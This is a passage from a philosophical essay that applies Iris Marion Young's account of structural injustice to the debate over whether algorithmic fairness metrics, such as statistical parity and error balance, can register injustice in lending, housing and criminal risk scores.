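- Marginalisation is the exclusion from useful participation in social life of people whom the labour system cannot or will not use.
- Powerlessness is the position of people who must take orders, rarely give them, and have little chance to use judgment or develop skills at work.
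- Cultural imperialism is the treatment of a dominant group's experience as the norm, which hides other groups' perspectives and marks their members as different.
- Violence is a form of oppression when members of a group live with the knowledge that others may attack them simply for belonging to it.

Each form of oppression can produce unequal shares, but Young thought that each also involves more than that. Her argument is most detailed for exploitation. Suppose a government made everyone's savings equal on 1 January. Factory owners would still keep the profit from other people's work, so savings would be unequal again by the following January. Young concluded that redistributing goods cannot end exploitation while the practices behind it stay the same.

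This is more convincing for savings than for factories. If the government had also divided ownership of the factories equally among the workers, no separate group of owners would collect the profit. The economist John Roemer defined exploitation by comparing what people could receive under a feasible distribution with the labour they put in. Young cites Reiman's objection that such definitions leave out force, because workers bargain within structures that give them few options. She could add that workers who take over a factory also gain the right to decide how to run it. Still, part of the remedy in this case would be to redistribute property.

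Her examples of gender exploitation fit her argument better. In much of the world's agriculture, women produce goods that men sell, and the men often keep all the income. Women also do much of the work of caring for other people's bodies and feelings, at home and in jobs such as nursing and waitressing, and receive relatively little such care from men. Higher pay or a larger family allowance would help many of these women, but neither would by itself change who does the caring.

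Marginalisation can also continue after material need has ended. Many old people have enough money to live comfortably but no recognised part in society's work, and Young thought the resulting boredom and loss of self-respect were injustices too. She suggested public works and self-employed collectives to involve people in socially useful activity outside the wage system.

### The processes behind a distribution

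Young refined the argument in her 2006 article "Taking the Basic Structure Seriously". She argued that a focus on distribution leads philosophers to neglect the processes that produce distributions, a point she drew from both Karl Marx and the libertarian Robert Nozick.

Marx wrote that the distribution of consumer goods is only a consequence of how the conditions of production are distributed. If a few people own the land and factories and everyone else has only their labour to sell, the gap between profits and wages follows from that arrangement. Young used this remark as an epigraph in 1990.

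Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), objected to judging a society by the pattern of its holdings. He asked readers to start with whatever distribution they considered just, and then suppose that a million basketball fans each paid 25 cents to see Wilt Chamberlain play. Chamberlain would end up $250,000 richer, and the original pattern would be gone, although everyone had paid willingly. Nozick concluded that the justice of a holding depends on its history, and that people are entitled to what they have if each step in that history was a fair original acquisition or a voluntary transfer.

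Young agreed that the history matters but rejected voluntary agreement as the test. The test is too weak for Sandy's case, where every sale and lease was voluntary but together they narrowed the options of tenants who had no part in them. Young therefore wanted to evaluate the combined effects of many transactions, along with the rules that shape them.

In the 2006 article, Young identifies three matters that a focus on distribution obscures: how jobs are defined, who holds decision-making power, and which behaviour counts as normal. Her earlier cases illustrate each.

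Philosophers who discuss the distribution of jobs usually ask who gets the good ones. Young also asked why some jobs combine low pay with monotony and constant orders, while others offer recognition and room to learn. A firm could recruit its typists in proportion to the population, and every one of them would still spend the day entering numbers at a monitored speed. On a construction site, labourers take orders from electricians and carpenters, who get the credit for the work. Giving every child an equal chance of becoming an electrician would be fairer to the children, but it would not change the labourer's job.

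The waste plant illustrates decision-making power. A state could calculate every town's share of pollution and choose the site that made the shares most equal. Residents of the chosen town could still object that officials had decided for them.

Young used welfare to show how an idea of normal behaviour can harm people. Many people assume that full citizens are independent. Those who rely on public support therefore seem to have given up part of their claim to privacy and choice, and officials can question them, set rules for them and decide what they need. A larger payment would make them less poor but would not restore their standing. Young, like the feminist philosophers she cites, replied that dependence is a basic human condition, since everyone starts life as a child and most people are sick or frail at some time. She wanted institutions to give dependent people respect and a part in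 decisions without first requiring them to become independent.

### Rawls's defence

Rawls made the basic structure of society the subject of justice, so it is hard to accuse him of ignoring institutions. His principles cover much more than income. They require fair competition for jobs and offices and equal basic liberties, including political liberties that are worth roughly as much to the poor as to the rich. In his late work he rejected even a generous welfare state if it let a few people control the economy. He wrote in *A Theory of Justice* that nobody in a well-ordered society need depend servilely on others or have to choose between monotonous, deadening jobs, which is close to what the clerical workers were demanding.

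Part of the disagreement is about how to use the word "justice". Rawls thought a standard for the distributive aspects of the basic structure was one part of a larger social ideal that also covered society's other virtues. Young wanted to count more of that ideal as justice. This matters in practice because people generally think they can insist on justice but may have to wait for an ideal.

Young's criticism still holds where Rawls noticed a problem but offered no principle for dealing with it. Fair equality of opportunity regulates who gets a job, but it does not limit how much drudgery or obedience the job may involve. Rawls also listed the family among society's major institutions in 1971 without examining who does the housework. Both are gaps in Rawls's theory, but a philosopher who thinks in terms of distribution might be able to fill them.

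### Distributing power

The obvious way to fill the gaps is to treat power as a good and ask who has too little of it. People can have equal or unequal numbers of votes, seats on a company's board and vetoes over waste plants. The view that power belongs to whole social systems does not rule this out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* quotes a definition on which social systems give people differing power to act. It also reports Martin Saar's argument that this view is a more complex version of the idea that individuals exercise power over one another, not an alternative to it. Marx also refers to a distribution of the conditions of production in the remark Young chose as her epigraph.

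Young therefore goes too far if she means that nobody can sensibly speak of distributing power. But we learn little from how much power each person has unless we also know how they stand in relation to each other. Suppose two partners in a shop take turns giving the orders, each in charge every other week. In the shop next door, two partners decide everything together. Both pairs divide power equally, but each partner in the first shop spends half the time under the other's command.

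A defender of distribution can fairly reply that the partners next door each have more control over their work, and that how much control people have matters as well as whether they have it equally. But to give this reply, the defender must look at who gives orders to whom and decide that taking orders is a loss. Young's account of domination explains why it is one. So the language of distribution can express her conclusion about the shops, but only after someone has examined the relations she accused philosophers of overlooking.

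### Fraser on redistribution and recognition

The American philosopher Nancy Fraser agreed with Young that justice involves more than economics but divided the subject differently. Her *From Redistribution to Recognition* separates socioeconomic injustices, such as exploitation and poverty, from cultural ones, such as disrespect and invisibility. Socioeconomic injustices call for redistribution, and cultural ones call for recognition, such as revaluing a despised identity. Fraser holds that justice requires both. She treats the division as an analytical one and accepts that the two kinds of injustice reinforce each other in practice.

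Fraser's "redistribution" is much broader than Young's. It includes transferring income, reorganising the division of labour and putting investment under democratic control. If the Ohio workers demanded to take over their plant, Fraser would call that redistribution, while Young would say it went beyond redistribution. The two philosophers disagree less about what should change in such cases than about what to call it. Young's claim that redistribution leaves exploitation in place holds only if "redistribution" means sharing out goods.

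Fraser raises a problem that Young's list of five forms does not bring out. Demands for recognition tend to emphasise what is distinctive about a group, while demands for redistribution often call for abolishing the economic arrangements that make the group distinct. For example, feminists who want to end the gender division of labour want sex to matter less at work. If they also demand more respect for caring as women's work, they may strengthen the association between women and caring that they are trying to break.

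Young held that a just society would respect group differences and help people maintain them. This is plausible for differences of language or religion, but less so for groups distinguished mainly by their place in an unjust economy. People confined to menial work, for example, would probably prefer to stop being such a group.

Young answered that Fraser's dichotomous framework created the conflict, because movements often demand respect as a means to economic equality. In *A Rejoinder to Iris Young*, Fraser insisted that the divisions between the social and the cultural left are real, and remarked that she and Young seemed to live in different worlds. How often demands for respect conflict with demands for economic equality is partly an empirical question, and the answer may differ between movements.

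Young is more convincing than Fraser on decision-making power. A town that objects to having no say over a waste plant may be neither poor nor despised, so its complaint may be neither economic nor cultural. Fraser suggests in a footnote that political participation could count as either, depending on the perspective. She later added political representation as a third dimension of justice, which brought her closer to Young on this point.

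### Judging structures by their effects

Someone could accept that social structures matter but hold that they matter only because they affect what people end up with. On this view, a structure is unjust if and only if it leaves some people with less than their fair share. If each person would always have the same income, safety and free time under either of two sets of rules, neither set would be more just than the other.

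To test this view, suppose the company in the Ohio case had promised to pay every worker full wages until retirement and to make up the city's lost taxes. The residents would have had much less to complain about. Young would say that they still had a grievance, because one private company could decide the future of their city without asking them. Their security would depend on its generosity, and another company might be less generous. This argument will persuade people who think it is bad to live at someone else's mercy even when that person behaves well, but it gives no independent reason to anyone who thinks a power does no harm until somebody uses it badly.

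Young's definition of structural injustice includes deprivation, which is partly about how goods are distributed, and she did not claim that a structure could be unjust without affecting anyone. She disagreed with this reply about which effects count. She included people's exclusion from decisions and the waste of their abilities, whether or not they also lost money.

Even someone who cares only about how resources are distributed has reason to examine how power works. Claassen and Herzog (2021) point out in *Making Power Explicit* that each allocation of resources affects who has power, and those power relations affect whether a just allocation can last. Two countries could have identical incomes this year, but if the richest families in one also choose its lawmakers and set its labour rules, the two countries' incomes are unlikely to stay identical.

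## The argument that fairness metrics cannot register structural injustice

Kasirzadeh holds that Young's criticism of distributive theories also applies to fairness metrics, since most of them translate distributive principles into statistics. Her argument has four steps:

1. Fairness metrics test how an algorithm distributes something, such as loans, errors or risk scores.
2. Some injustice lies in the social processes behind a distribution, and an algorithm that distributes its outputs differently may leave those processes as they are.
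3. An algorithm is part of the institutions that use it, so whether its use is just depends partly on those processes.
4. An algorithm can therefore satisfy a fairness metric while the system it belongs to remains unjust.

Kasirzadeh mentions a few exceptions to the first step, such as proposals to judge an algorithm by its procedure rather than its results. The second step comes from Young. The third relies on research that treats algorithms as "sociotechnical", meaning that understanding them requires understanding the people and institutions around them.

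Kasirzadeh wrote in a preprint that not all problems of social injustice have distributive solutions, but narrowed the claim in the published version to *local* distributive solutions, meaning roughly those that change only what the algorithm hands out. The narrower claim is easier to defend. A housing shortage may well have a distributive solution, such as taxing landowners to pay for new homes, but a bank cannot bring that about by adjusting its loan algorithm.

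### Mandy's loan

Kasirzadeh illustrates the argument with a story like Sandy's. Mandy is a low-paid worker and single mother of two in a fast-growing city. A technology company, called the Tech Giant in the story, has moved into the city and wants to automate services in its institutions. The company's well-paid employees compete to buy homes, and housing costs rise. Some poorer workers end up in makeshift shelters under road bypasses or camp in parks at night.

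Mandy's landlord evicts her so that he can renovate and charge more. Other landlords are raising their rents too, and she can no longer afford to rent anywhere. She applies for a loan from a bank that now uses an algorithm to allocate loans because of the Tech Giant's involvement.

Under public pressure over housing, the company decides to offer residents low-interest loans. Its in-house ethicists propose that the algorithm satisfy a metric called equality of opportunity. This is usually defined as one of the two conditions of error balance, that people who would repay have the same chance of approval in every group. Mandy gets the maximum loan, and the company announces in a press release that it has "operationalized social justice".

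The loan does not change why Mandy lost her home. The company's employees can still outbid her, and the city has no more homes than before. If many residents get such loans, they may bid rents up further. Kasirzadeh expects Mandy to fall into debt and end up worse off.

That would count as a failure under the metric only if Mandy defaulted, because a correct lending decision is defined by repayment. If she repaid by skipping meals, the bank would record the loan as a success.

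No single actor dominated Sandy's housing market, but Kasirzadeh blames Mandy's situation largely on one extremely powerful company, along with the mayor, the city council and others. Some readers may see this as ordinary wrongdoing by a company and lax officials, although hiring engineers and paying them well is legal and normal. The argument about metrics holds in either case, because the approval rates would be the same whether the company had raised rents through a conspiracy or by recruiting staff.

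### Six hundred flats for a thousand people

A simpler example shows what a metric leaves out. A city agency has 600 flats and 1,000 applicants with nowhere else to live, 500 in group A and 500 in group B. The table shows possible outcomes under four selection rules.

| Selection rule | Flats for group A | Flats for group B | Gap in acceptance rates | People without a home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
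| Equal rates | 300 | 300 | 0 points | 400 |
| Most savings first | 400 | 200 | 40 points | 400 |
| Most children first | 250 | 350 | 20 points | 400 |
| Everyone in group A first | 500 | 100 | 80 points | 400 |

Only the first rule satisfies statistical parity. The rules determine which 400 people go without a home, but none of them can reduce that number.

If *a* flats go to group A and *b* to group B, the gap in acceptance rates is |*a* − *b*| / 500, and the number of people without a home is 1,000 − (*a* + *b*). The metric depends only on the difference between *a* and *b*, while the shortage depends only on their sum. An agency with 100 flats could achieve perfect statistical parity by giving 50 to each group, leaving 900 people homeless. An agency with 1,000 flats could achieve the same parity by housing everyone.

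The other metrics do no better. Suppose the agency wants tenants who will pay the rent, and 400 people in each group would do so. Even with perfect predictions, it has to turn away 200 of these 800 applicants. If it turns away 100 from each group and accepts nobody who would fail to pay, the two groups have equal error rates. The number of flats doesn't affect calibration either, because calibration depends only on whether the scores match how often applicants would pay.

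The choice of rule still matters. Putting families with children first is easier to defend than putting everyone in group A first, though each rule turns away 400 people. The agency's figures also reflect the shortage, since a 60% acceptance rate means that 40% of applicants got nothing. The metric leaves out this information when it compares the two groups. But even the full figures would not show whether a storm or a zoning board had caused the shortage.

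The 400 people have a complaint that doesn't depend on how the agency treated anyone else. Fazelpour and Lipton, in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, call such complaints non-comparative. They imagine a judge who denies parole to every defendant without considering the facts. The judge treats all groups equally, so comparing groups reveals no disparity, but he has violated every defendant's right to a proper hearing.

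The example also assumes that the number of flats is fixed. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, criticises researchers for assuming the same of welfare budgets and similar resources. Collecting data and building a model cost money that an agency could spend on helping more people. Narayanan cites work by Juan Carlos Perdomo showing that, under certain conditions, spending the money that way does more good even if the agency becomes slightly worse at identifying the neediest. If the housing agency gave up its software and rented ten more flats, 390 people would still be without a home. The agency would not have found this option by comparing acceptance rates.

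### Which applicants are alike

Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach (2022) argue in *Proceed with Caution* that procedures in an unjust society are often unjust themselves. Their argument challenges the view that the loan procedure was fair even though Mandy's housing market is unjust.

They describe an American mortgage lender whose algorithm predicts defaults accurately and gives the same answer to everyone with the same credit risk. Applicant A is a single mother with gaps in her employment because she couldn't find affordable childcare. B and C are a couple in a district that was once redlined, meaning that lenders refused to lend there because of the residents' race. The district has underfunded schools and is close to a polluting highway. The algorithm rejects all three, along with D, who poses the same credit risk but has experienced no comparable injustice that helps explain it.

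Fair procedures have to treat like cases alike, and the lender seems to be doing so. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach reply that A, B and C are not like D, because unjust conditions helped to make them risky borrowers. Those conditions affect both the information on the application, such as the postcode, and the chance of default. While the conditions last, the algorithm's predictions stay accurate, so the lender has no commercial reason to look into them. Even temperature can reflect past discrimination. Formerly redlined districts are hotter because they have more pavement and fewer trees, so heat might predict default.

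Comparing results by race does not solve the problem, because knowing an applicant's race is not enough to tell how injustice has affected that person. The same result can also affect two people differently. Suppose the lender rejects Ana, a Black woman, and Betty, a white woman in a similar position. Being refused the loan may harm Ana more, because it combines with disadvantages she faces elsewhere, but a metric counts the two rejections the same.

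Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach think researchers could improve many existing metrics. They worry mainly that lenders who satisfy one of these metrics will wrongly believe they have treated people justly. They want decision-makers to learn more about applicants' circumstances before acting on a score.

It is less clear what the lender should do for A once it knows her circumstances. If she really is likely to default, a mortgage could leave her as deep in debt as Mandy. She needs childcare, which a mortgage lender doesn't provide. The lender can also point out that it would lose as much on a bad loan to A as on one to D. The two applicants are therefore alike for predicting losses, but only A has a complaint against her society. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach establish that this complaint isn't visible in the lender's figures, but they don't show that a better lending procedure could resolve it.

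### Lessons from discrimination law

Hoffmann (2019), in *Where fairness fails*, argues that work on algorithmic fairness has inherited three weaknesses from American antidiscrimination law.

One is the search for a culprit. The legal scholar Alan Freeman argued in 1978 that the US Supreme Court had made victims of discrimination identify a blameworthy person and trace a specific harm to that person's conduct, which left wider social conditions outside the law's reach. Hoffmann thinks that many researchers have merely replaced the bad actor with bad data or a bad algorithm, which they then try to repair. In the flats example, there may be no such fault to find.

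Courts also tended to consider one characteristic at a time. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw showed that Black women lost discrimination cases partly because courts compared them with Black men or with white women, each of whom had an advantage that Black women lacked. The same thing can happen in an audit. Suppose an employer receives 100 applications from each of four groups and hires 30 Black women, 70 Black men, 70 white women and 30 white men. It has hired half of the applicants of each race and half of each sex, so it passes separate tests for race and sex, even though it hired only 30% of the Black women who applied.

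An auditor can catch this by testing each combination of race and sex. Hoffmann considers such tests an improvement but thinks they miss much of Crenshaw's point about how institutions create and rank social categories. She adds that a focus on disadvantaged groups draws attention away from how the same institutions favour everyone else.

The third weakness is a focus on rights, opportunities and resources. Hoffmann cites Safiya Noble's account of the degrading results that Google once returned for the search "black girls". The search engine did not deny anyone a job or a loan, so there was no decision to compare across groups. Young's book describes a similar complaint from Black and Arab Americans about how television portrayed them.

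Hoffmann also points out that equal error rates can have unequal consequences, because people with money and time are better able to challenge a mistake. Suppose a system wrongly flags 10% of the innocent people in each of two groups. If half of those wrongly flagged in the richer group get the decision reversed, but only a tenth in the poorer group do, 5% of innocent people in the richer group stay flagged, compared with 9% in the poorer one. An auditor who looked only at the algorithm's output would report no difference.

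Hoffmann says these limits are not a "fatal diagnosis". The last example supports her, since an auditor who followed the appeals could measure the gap. The harm in the search results is harder to capture with metrics, because it lies in how the results portray Black girls.

### Explanation and judgment

Himmelreich and Lim, in *AI and Structural Injustice*, divide structural injustice into two parts: a structural explanation of how a disadvantage arises and persists, and a theory of justice that says what is wrong with it. A fairness metric contains neither. When the housing agency favours applicants with savings, the metric shows a gap of 40 percentage points in acceptance rates, but someone still has to find out why group B has less saved and decide whether the reason gives its members a claim to more of the flats.

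Most metrics would also give the same result if the two groups were swapped. Fazelpour and Lipton give the example of American universities, where East Asian students appear to do better than white students despite past discrimination, while Black students do worse partly because of it. Simple statistical parity counts both gaps in the share of places as violations that need the same correction.

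Himmelreich and Lim argue that structural injustice even makes it hard to know what fair treatment would be. Suppose an employer hires Emily instead of Lakisha because Emily seems better qualified. On their account, a fair employer counts only the differences that would exist in a just society, but nobody can observe how the two women would have compared in one. Fair treatment may also fail to bring about justice. Like the landlord's deposit rule, a university's test-score requirement is the same for everyone but keeps out applicants whose schools could not prepare them. Himmelreich and Lim think that justice may sometimes require preferential treatment that is unfair in this narrow sense.

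The effects of an algorithm also depend on where people use it. Himmelreich and Lim mention automatic licence plate readers, which check passing cars against a list of wanted vehicles. Suppose these readers wrongly match one plate in 10,000, whoever is driving. If officials install them mainly in areas where Black Americans are more likely to live, residents there might pass a reader 1,000 times a year, while people elsewhere pass one 100 times. Those residents would face a false match about once every ten years, compared with about once a century for people elsewhere.

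The error rate per reading is equal, so error balance does not reveal the problem, but a count of false matches per resident would. This is a difficulty for the view that no metric could register such effects, because the auditor only has to divide by the number of residents instead of the number of readings. But the new figure would not explain why officials put the readers where they did.

### Rawls and the metrics

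Even if fairness metrics come from theories of distributive justice, their limits may not be due to Rawls, whose work researchers have misapplied, according to Silva (2025) in *Justice and AI Fairness*. Some researchers use the difference principle to compare races or sexes, although Rawls meant it to protect the people with the least income and wealth. On Silva's reading, Rawls's theory of how to move from an unjust society to a just one would allow a particular form of racism or sexism to continue if that were necessary to make the transition. The theory therefore cannot be used to judge a single sexist hiring algorithm directly.

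Silva prefers Young, who explains how people reproduce racism and sexism through habits they may not notice. Young also shows how people can uncover these habits by comparing their experiences. Women who did this from the 1960s onwards began to use the term "sexual harassment" for behaviour that others had dismissed as flirting. Similarly, people who each blamed bad luck when they were refused parole might discover a pattern and report it to the algorithm's developers. Silva expects such discussions to supplement the existing tests, especially where privacy law keeps developers from using data on race or sex.

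This is a plausible use of Young's ideas, but people who have been refused parole cannot tell from their own stories how often the board refused others with similar records. Their discussions can suggest a pattern, and comparing refusal rates can then show whether it is real.

Silva's reading of Rawls supports the narrower version of Kasirzadeh's argument. Rawls would have judged the rules of property and finance in Mandy's city as well as the bank's loans. The metrics are limited in scope mainly because researchers apply them to one algorithm at a time, which a theory of distribution does not require.

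### Incomplete, irrelevant or harmful

Kasirzadeh makes three claims of different strength about fairness metrics: that they are incomplete, that they are irrelevant in some unjust settings, and that they can do harm by making an unjust system look acceptable.

Mandy's case supports the first claim. One convincing example of an algorithm that meets a metric within an unjust system is enough to show that meeting the metric does not prove the system is just. The metrics may still be useful, and Kasirzadeh herself describes structural and distributive justice as "complements to each other, not competitors".

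Elsewhere she goes further, saying that the fair decision to give Mandy a loan might be "fully irrelevant", and that the algorithm's fairness is "largely beside the point" if the company is helping to cause the injustice. Suppose instead that, among applicants who would repay, the algorithm rejected women twice as often as men. Rents would be just as high and homes just as scarce, but the women would have an additional complaint, which the equality of opportunity metric would reveal. The metric is irrelevant to why Mandy lost her home but relevant to whether the bank treats its applicants fairly, so her case supports the second claim only if that claim is limited to why she lost her home.

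The claim about harm is partly empirical, so a fictional case cannot settle it. Kasirzadeh calls the danger "ethics washing", in which a company presents a small mathematical change as an ethical solution. In the story, the company boasts about its fair algorithm, but Kasirzadeh does not say whether the housing campaigners believed the company or stopped campaigning.

Fazelpour and Lipton report that the hiring platform pymetrics described its system as "proven to be free of gender and ethnic bias" based on statistical parity alone. Narayanan says that sellers of hiring software have gained good publicity from bias audits but, as far as he knows, have never allowed independent tests of whether their products predict job performance. Retorio, a tool that scores video interviews, gave a candidate a much higher score when journalists digitally added a bookshelf to the background. A tool like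 that could give every racial group the same average score and still be useless for choosing staff.

Enforcing a metric can also hurt the people it should help. Fazelpour and Lipton describe a study of admissions to a graduate programme in computer science. The algorithm had to achieve statistical parity between men and women without using the applicants' sex, so it gave extra weight to characteristics more common among women, such as an interest in human–computer interaction. This improved the overall numbers but penalised women who had applied to work in male-dominated fields such as machine learning.

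These cases show that companies can misuse a metric and that enforcing one carelessly can backfire, but they don't show that people would do more about injustice without metrics. Narayanan thinks it is unclear whether the push for fairness has merely failed to reduce injustice in areas such as hiring or has made it worse, and notes that the question is hard to test. He also credits the movement with some successes, such as Amazon's decision to scrap a CV-screening tool after it turned out to favour men. Davis and Williams are more radical, and in a book for the University of California Press they want to replace fairness with "algorithmic reparation", which centres on repair and redress. To justify giving up fairness metrics altogether, they would need to show that cases like Amazon's would have come to light without the metrics, or that the harm the metrics do outweighs such gains.

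### What a loan metric is for

People who use the metrics may feel that this argument is misdirected, since nobody designed a test of one loan algorithm to judge a housing market. Likewise, a restaurant's hygiene certificate doesn't show whether the owner pays the cooks properly, but that is no reason to criticise the inspector.

This is correct as a defence of the metrics. It also fits a common usage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some people reserve "fairness" for comparisons between people and use "justice" for whether each person gets what they are due. On this usage, the agency that gives 300 flats to each group may have chosen its tenants fairly even if the city has wronged all 400 people left without a home. Kasirzadeh can agree, because her conclusion is about the whole system and not only the algorithm.

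But the same defence limits what anyone can claim after passing the test. If the metric covers only loans, the Tech Giant may say that its loans meet a standard of equal opportunity, but not that it has put social justice into practice, just as the restaurant owner may not offer the hygiene certificate as proof of good wages.

A company can also influence an audit by choosing what is tested. The Tech Giant helped to drive up rents and then chose to be judged on its loans, and an auditor who examines only the loans accepts that choice. Narayanan finds a similar problem in hiring. Employers mostly use automated personality tests for low-paid jobs in shops and call centres, and rarely for the psychologists and software engineers who create such tests. Even if each test treats men and women, or Black and white applicants, exactly alike, auditors who check one test at a time will not notice that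 poorer applicants are assessed by a machine while better-paid ones are usually interviewed by a person.

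## The argument that group metrics detect part of structural injustice

Hertweck and colleagues agree with Kasirzadeh that passing a fairness metric does not prove a system just. But they still describe group metrics as tests for "structural injustices" because, they argue, no real system gives everyone what an ideal of justice requires, and the people it fails may come mostly from one group.

### Who bears the shortfalls

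Theories of distributive justice are mostly about what each individual should get. One ideal is that equally deserving people get equal shares. Another, called sufficientarianism, is that everyone gets enough, and inequality above that level doesn't matter. Lenders, schools and welfare offices always fall short of such ideals to some extent. Hertweck and colleagues think group metrics serve to check whether these failures burden some groups more than others, and they call that pattern a structural injustice.

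Their test has two steps. The analyst first chooses an ideal and measures how far each individual is from it. If everyone has exactly what the ideal requires, the test ends there. If not, the analyst then judges whether the distribution is close enough to the ideal and compares those distances across groups.

One of their examples for the equal-shares ideal is a biased teacher. Suppose 100 students all deserve a B, worth 3 points. The teacher gives a B to the 95 students in group 1 and a C, worth 2 points, to the five in group 2. The variance of the grades, a measure of their spread, is only 0.0475, so the grading might count as close to equal. But comparing the group averages, 3 and 2, reveals the bias.

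Suppose a bank clerk decides equally deserving people's loan applications by tossing a coin. If a loan counts as 1 and a refusal as 0, the variance is about 0.25, the highest possible for a yes-or-no outcome. The loans are distributed very unequally among individuals, but the approval rate is about 50% in every group because the coin toss doesn't depend on group membership.

A minimum-threshold ideal calls for a different comparison. Suppose each person needs 100 units of food to survive.

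| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People with enough | 95, with 102 units each | 5, with 300 units each |
| People without enough | 5, with 20 units each | 95, with 95 units each |
| Average | about 98 units | about 105 units |

On average, group 2 has enough to eat and group 1 does not, although 95 of the 100 people in group 2 are starving. Hertweck and colleagues therefore compare the share of each group that reaches the threshold, 95% in group 1 and 5% in group 2. They add that the shares of two groups can be equal even when almost everyone goes hungry, for example if only 1% of each group has enough to eat.

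The individual step answers part of the objection based on the 600 flats. If the ideal is a home for everyone, 400 of the 1,000 applicants fall short of it under every selection rule, and this step counts them. A group metric can also register the shortage if it requires a minimum rate for each group instead of equal rates, as Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell have proposed. An agency that had to house at least 80% of each group would fail if it housed only 60% of each. Neither the individual count nor the group rates would show why the city has so few flats.

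### How much of the disagreement is about words

Hertweck and colleagues say in a footnote that their use of "structural injustice" is "not identical" to Young's. They use the term only for what an analyst can evaluate from a decision system's data. Kasirzadeh can therefore deny that metrics detect structural injustice in Young's sense without contradicting Hertweck and colleagues, who hold that metrics test for it in their own sense.

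The two senses apply to different cases. The biased teacher is an identifiable wrongdoer, so Young would not have called the low grades a structural injustice. Sandy's case involves no single decision system whose misses an analyst could compare.

A question about causes remains. Hertweck and colleagues imagine six workers in two groups, one with names beginning with A and the other with B. In one version, the groups alternate up the pay scale from €10 to €60 an hour, so the A workers average €30 and the B workers €40. In the other, the B workers hold the three lowest-paid places, and the averages are €50 for A and €20 for B. They argue that anyone concerned about structural injustice should prefer the alternating version. But they first stipulate that the groups are about equally talented and motivated and that the inequality comes from unequal opportunities. Without that stipulation, the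 example would be much like Lyon's society in which surnames and incomes line up by coincidence.

The wages alone cannot establish the cause, and Hertweck and colleagues write only that a notable difference between groups "hints at" structural injustice. Young could accept that, so the substantive question is how strongly such a difference indicates structural injustice.

### Gaps as symptoms

Young treated gaps between groups as a reason to look for the process that produced them, and an auditor who finds a gap in a lender's approval rates can do the same.

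Fleisher develops the most detailed version of this idea in *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*. He argues that a metric provides evidence about whether a system is fair, which later findings can outweigh or explain away, rather than a definition of fairness or a condition that every fair system must meet. Similarly, fingerprints on a murder weapon are evidence of guilt even though some murderers wear gloves and some murder weapons were stolen from innocent people. Fleisher wants auditors to use the relevant moral principles and their knowledge of the social setting to work out what results a fair system would produce there, then compare these with the actual results.

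A gap in hiring rates is stronger evidence of injustice when such gaps rarely appear without it. Suppose 20 of 100 employers have practices that unjustly shut out a group, and 18 of the 20 show a gap. If 24 of the other 80 also show one for innocent reasons, such as a small number of applicants, then 18 of the 42 employers with gaps, or 43%, have unjust practices. If only four of the other 80 show one, the share is 18 of 22, or 82%. A gap justifies an investigation in both cases, but only in the second would an auditor probably find an injustice.

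Fleisher applies this reasoning to COMPAS. The conflict between calibration and error balance is a sign that Black and white defendants have different rates of rearrest. He takes that difference as evidence of past and possibly continuing injustice, such as unequal economic opportunities or biased policing. He thinks a fair score would satisfy both metrics in a just society.

This particular symptom, the difference in rearrest rates, is visible without calculating error rates. The false positive rates also show that the difference burdens Black defendants who were flagged but not rearrested.

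### Whether unequal error rates indicate unfairness

Philosophers disagree about what unequal error rates indicate. Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, focuses on the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate, because it reflects how a decision-maker weighs the two kinds of mistake. The English jurist William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Airport security staff make the opposite trade-off, because a needless search does little harm compared with missing a terrorist who may kill people. On ProPublica's figures, the ratio for COMPAS is about 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants, as if the courts were applying a harsher standard to Black defendants.

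Hellman concedes that this appearance can mislead. If the police arrested the first 100 people they met, a court would release far more of them than of 100 people arrested on strong evidence, even under the same standard of proof. She therefore treats unequal ratios only as a reason for officials to spend money on checking the data, and to ask whether an accurate prediction adds to an earlier injustice. For example, a parole board might find that prisoners who were abused as children reoffend more often. If it keeps them in prison longer for that reason, its prediction may be correct, but it harms them again because they were abused.

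In *Fairness in machine learning*, Long (2020) denies that unequal false positive rates measure unfairness. He imagines a teacher grading two sections of 30 students. In section 1, 20 papers deserve an A and ten deserve a B. In section 2, ten deserve an A and 20 deserve a B. The teacher's Bs are correct 80% of the time in both sections. She gives ten Bs in section 1, two of them wrongly, and 20 in section 2, four of them wrongly. The false positive rate, meaning the share of A-quality papers that get a B, is therefore 10% in section 1 (two of 20) and 40% in section 2 (four of ten).

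A student in section 2 who deserved an A complains that his section made him four times as likely to get the wrong grade. Long replies that the student can complain about the mistake but not about unfairness to his section. This reply is persuasive, since the teacher would have graded the same paper the same way in either section.

But suppose the university had put everyone with an evening job into section 2 and opened the library only in the evenings. Long would still be right about the grading. But the gap in wrong grades would give someone a reason to ask why so few papers in section 2 deserved an A, and the answer would be that the library was open only while those students were at work. Long's example shows that a gap need not be the grader's fault, but it leaves open whether the gap has an unjust cause.

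*On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (Hedden, 2021) describes a case with no unjust causes. Each person receives a random coin, labelled with its chance of landing heads, and goes at random to one of two rooms. An algorithm predicts heads for every coin with a chance above 50%. In room A, 12 coins have a 75% chance and eight have a 12.5% chance. In room B, ten have a 60% chance and ten have a 40% chance. If the coins land heads as often as their labels indicate, ten of the 20 people in each room get heads. The false positive rate is 30% in room A and 40% in room B, and the false negative rate is 10% in room A and 40% in room B. The algorithm therefore violates every fairness metric Hedden considers except calibration, even though the base rates are equal and nobody has treated anyone unfairly.

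In *People are not coins*, Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022) object that the labels in Hedden's example give each person's own chance, whereas real tools usually infer one person's chance from other people's records. They argue that such inferences can violate a person's right to be treated as an individual, so the example does not show that error-rate metrics are unnecessary for these tools. Fleisher replies that a factory could label each coin by how earlier coins from the same production run had landed, and the error rates would still differ without unfairness.

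If metrics are only evidence of unfairness, Hedden's coin example is a false alarm, and a test can be useful even if it sometimes gives false alarms. Hedden accepts that unequal error rates may be prima facie evidence of unfairness. He also notes that real groups with equal base rates would probably have more similar risks than the groups in his two rooms, which suggests that false alarms of this exact kind are uncommon.

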